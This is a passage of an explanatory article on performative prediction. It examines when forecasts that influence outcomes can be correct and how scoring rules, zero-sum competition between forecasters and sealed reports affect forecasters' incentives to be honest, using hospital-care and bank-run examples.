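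Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary for someone who knows only the diagram. If the action separates the forecast from the outcome, exactly one conditional forecast is correct, P(Y | A). If some route goes around the action, at least one world fits the diagram but has no correct forecast. They construct such a world by making the outcome probabilities depend on the forecast, along that route, in a way that always makes the forecast wrong. Other worlds with the same diagram may still have a correct forecast, as the discouraged patient shows, but the diagram alone cannot rule out a world that has none.

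Separation can also fail when the forecast has no direct effect on anyone's health. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail, and that 30% of the frail patients and 10% of the others die when given extra care. The doctors give everyone this care if the forecast death rate among those who receive it is 20% or lower, and otherwise give it only to the frail. If the forecast is 20%, everyone gets the care and 20% of them die. If the forecast is 30%, only the frail get it and 30% of them die. Either forecast would be correct if issued, because the forecast changes who is treated. Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results by assuming that no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome.

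The remedy in both cases is to condition on more than the action. The hospital can ask for separate forecasts for frail and robust patients. For the patient who might exercise, it can ask for all four figures in the table, none of which depends on what the patient hears. It can then tell the patient that exercise cuts the risk of the operation from 30% to 10%, which is a better reason to exercise than one alarming number. The patient decides whether to exercise, so the hospital still has to guess, but here the guess doesn't matter because the operation is safer whether or not the patient exercises.

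Climate projections already take this form. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projects temperatures for several scenarios of air pollution. Governments may change their policies in response, but the projection for a given scenario can still be right. A coarse option such as "pizza" fails the test because the forecast can still influence the choice of pizzeria.

Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. A frightening forecast might raise a heart patient's blood pressure, for example, and nobody can be sure they have listed every way a forecast might affect the outcome. Another approach is to forecast only a short way ahead. They cite a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that used horizons too short for new public health measures to make much difference.

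### Ordinary scores still fail

A lone forecaster may do better with a false conditional forecast even when a correct one exists. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecaster lies only about the option that nobody takes. Boeken and colleagues show that the forecast for the option taken can also be false.

In one example, the chance of a good outcome is 50% with option 1 and 25% with option 2. The decision maker takes option 2 if the forecast for option 1 is at most 40% and the forecast for option 2 is at least 40%. Otherwise they take option 1. Honest forecasts lead to option 1 and an expected quadratic loss of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 40% for both options leads the decision maker to option 2 and has an expected loss of 0.21, even though the forecast for option 2 is 15 percentage points too high.

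Their impossibility theorem extends this to every ordinary scoring rule under which some wrong forecast of an easy outcome beats a perfect forecast of a hard one. For each such rule, some way of reacting to forecasts makes a false report about the option taken score better than the truth. In *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, Boeken (2026) states the condition more simply, requiring that some outcomes be easier to forecast than others. Choosing at random some of the time does not fix this alone. If the decision maker in the example tosses a coin in one case out of three, the honest forecaster loses 0.24 on average and the dishonest one 0.22. To restore the incentive for honesty, the decision maker would also have to divide each score by the probability of the action taken, as Chen and colleagues proposed.

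The theorem requires honesty however the decision maker reacts, which is a strong requirement, and few people would choose by the rule in the example. One of the paper's two solutions therefore assumes a decision maker who always takes the option with the highest forecast utility. The forecaster receives the utility of the result plus a small bonus for accuracy, much as in Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme. Boeken and colleagues add a condition that stops the bonus from distorting the choice. Suppose utility and the accuracy score both run from 0 to 1, and the decision maker knows that any two options differ in expected utility by more than Δ. If the decision maker multiplies the accuracy score by Δ, no gain in accuracy can make up for recommending a worse option.

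In the intensive care example, the survival rate is 80% with care and 10% without it, so the multiplier could be almost 0.7. But with 1,024 treatment plans, at least two must have survival rates within 0.1 percentage points of each other. The multiplier must then be below 0.001, which leaves almost no reward for accurate probabilities.

Their other solution is to penalise only the error in a forecast and not the uncertainty of the outcome. A hospital with one patient cannot tell these apart, but it can if several patients receive the same treatment and the same forecast. Let p be the forecast and p̂ the share of n such patients who die. The penalty

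(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

equals (p − q)² on average, where q is the true chance of death. With two patients it is simply the product of the two errors. After an honest forecast of 20%, the forecaster loses 0.64 if both patients die, loses 0.04 if neither does and gains 0.16 if exactly one does. These average out to zero.

This method requires only that a correct forecast exists, not separation. A lone forecaster scored this way would give the discouraged patients a forecast of 20%. But the hospital needs at least two comparable patients for every treatment it uses, so the method does not help with a one-time decision.

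A lone forecaster under this penalty also has no reason to prefer the better treatment. Suppose the intensive care forecaster falsely claims that 95% of patients die with the care, and the hospital withholds it. The honest forecast that 90% die without the care has an expected penalty of zero, but so would honest forecasts for both options. The forecaster therefore no longer gains by steering the hospital away from the care, but doesn't lose either.

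Zero-sum scoring supplies the missing incentive, because a rival can improve its score by correcting the 95% figure. Boeken and colleagues mention Hudson's competition as another way around their theorem, and the two approaches are closely related. When one forecaster competes against an honest rival, subtracting the rival's score leaves an expected penalty of exactly (p − q)². The rival replaces the extra patients, so the method can work for a single decision, but the rival must know the true probabilities.

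No forecaster can outscore an honest rival on average, so honesty remains an equilibrium even under the strange decision rule for which ordinary scores fail. But this argument, like Hudson's theorem, depends on each option's outcome probabilities being fixed, so Hudson's competition and the paper's utility-based solution both need separation.

### When nobody can list the options

A newspaper that publishes the chance of a bank run cannot ask for a forecast for each option, because thousands of depositors will react in their own ways. For such cases, Hudson proposes using two forecasters with zero-sum scores. The first reports a probability p, which the newspaper publishes. The second sees p and then makes a report that stays sealed until the outcome is known.

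The forecasters can solve this by backward induction. Let f(p) be the true chance of a run after the newspaper publishes p. By the time the second forecaster reports, p is public and the sealed report cannot affect anyone, so the best reply is the true probability, f(p). The first forecaster foresees this reply. Only the errors affect a zero-sum quadratic score, so the first forecaster expects to earn

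−(p − f(p))².

This is zero at a fixed point and negative everywhere else. So if a fixed point exists, both forecasters report the same one in equilibrium. Hudson proves this for every zero-sum scoring rule and any number of forecasters with sealed reports. In the earlier bank example, where a lone forecaster understates the risk as 10%, the first forecaster of a pair reports the correct 20%.

Problems arise when there are several fixed points. Suppose depositors stay calm if the published chance of a run is below 50%, and the true chance is then 5%. If the published chance is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the true chance is 95%.

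| First report, published | True chance of a run | Second report, sealed | First forecaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 50% | 95% | 95% | −0.2025 |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The first forecaster gets the same score for publishing 5% as for publishing 95%, although the bank will probably survive one forecast and fail after the other.

Competition does remove one harmful preference. If a panic made a run 99% likely, a lone forecaster choosing between the two correct forecasts, 5% and 99%, would pick 99% because its expected loss is about 0.01, compared with about 0.05 for 5%. The paired forecaster would still be indifferent between them. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a lone forecaster always prefers either the lowest or the highest fixed point, because the expected score is convex.

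Because the first forecaster is indifferent between publishing 5% and 95%, any other interest can determine the choice. A forecaster who had bet even a penny on the bank's collapse would publish 95%. The newspaper could use the same indifference to make a run less likely, by paying the first forecaster an extra 0.001 if there is no run. This bonus is worth 0.00095 on average after a forecast of 5% and 0.00005 after one of 95%, so the forecaster would publish 5%. But the newspaper then has to say which outcome it prefers, which a symmetric scoring rule was meant to avoid.

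Hudson considers a more hopeful argument, that few disasters will be fixed points because people who hear a forecast of disaster will try to prevent it, but does not find it robust. The depositors are a counterexample, since they cause the run by each trying to protect their own savings.

A prediction market, like a newspaper that keeps correcting its forecast, can produce a consistent forecast, but the fixed point it reaches may not be a good one. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the market settles close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in it.

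The intensive care case has no fixed point. The first forecaster does best by reporting 70%, as a lone forecaster would, and the hospital withholds care. The second forecaster correctly reports 90%, but the hospital opens that report only after withholding care.

Acting on the second report instead would not help. That report would then determine the treatment, so the second forecaster would have the same reason not to go above 70%. The first forecaster's best report is again 70%, because any other figure would let the second forecaster win. Both report 70% and tie, and the patient goes without care.

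### Choosing which report to publish

The arrangement also depends on deciding in advance whose report the newspaper will publish. Suppose instead that both forecasters report at the same time and the newspaper publishes one report at random. Hudson proves that, under any zero-sum scoring rule, a correct forecast may then no longer be an equilibrium. For every forecast except the one that assigns all outcomes equal probability, some continuous response has that forecast as a fixed point but gives a forecaster a reason to abandon it.

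The quadratic score with two forecasters shows how. Suppose one forecaster reports a fixed point p* and the other switches from p* to p. Half the time the newspaper publishes p and the true chance becomes f(p). The rest of the time it publishes p*, which is correct. The forecaster who switches expects to gain

½[(p* − f(p))² − (p − f(p))²] − ½(p − p*)² = (p − p*)(f(p) − p).

Switching from p* to p gains on average whenever publishing p would move the true chance even further from p* than p is. In the bank example, suppose both forecasters report 5% and one switches to 50%. If the newspaper publishes the 50%, the true chance of a run becomes 95%, so the forecaster who switched is off by 45 points and the honest one by 90. If it publishes the 5%, the one who switched is off by 45 points and the honest one is exactly right. On average the switch gains 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. The forecasters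 cannot settle on 95% either, because one of them could gain almost as much by switching to just under 50%.

The formula also implies that, in this case, if f is continuous and its curve crosses the diagonal only once, the fixed point there remains an equilibrium. If the curve crosses more than once, no fixed point remains an equilibrium. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank run, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, a forecaster can gain about 0.015 by switching from 10% to 80%, and can also gain by switching away from 60% or 90%. The forecasters can then reach an equilibrium only by choosing their reports at random, and some of those reports will be false.

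A newspaper that wants to prevent a run might do better to publish the more reassuring of two simultaneous reports. This applies the optimistic rule to a single forecast. Suppose both forecasters report a 95% chance of a run. If one switches to 5%, the newspaper publishes that report, the depositors stay calm, and the forecaster who switched beats the other by 0.81. Once both say 5%, neither can gain by changing.

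But this fails if depositors respond too strongly near the harmless fixed point. Suppose the true chance is 2% plus four fifths of the published figure, so that the correct forecast is 10%. A forecaster who says 5% lowers the true chance to 6%, which is closer to 5% than to an honest rival's 10%, so the newspaper has encouraged its forecasters to understate the risk.

Forecasters who report in turn and reason backward about each other's reports reach a figure that is consistent with its own effects, if one exists. The decision maker also needs forecasts of the options to get a good outcome.

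For example, suppose the central bank can guarantee all deposits, and that with the guarantee the chance of a run is 1% whatever the newspaper prints. Without it, the chance is 5% or 95%, depending on the published forecast. The central bank does not need to know which of the two would apply, because the guarantee is better in either case.
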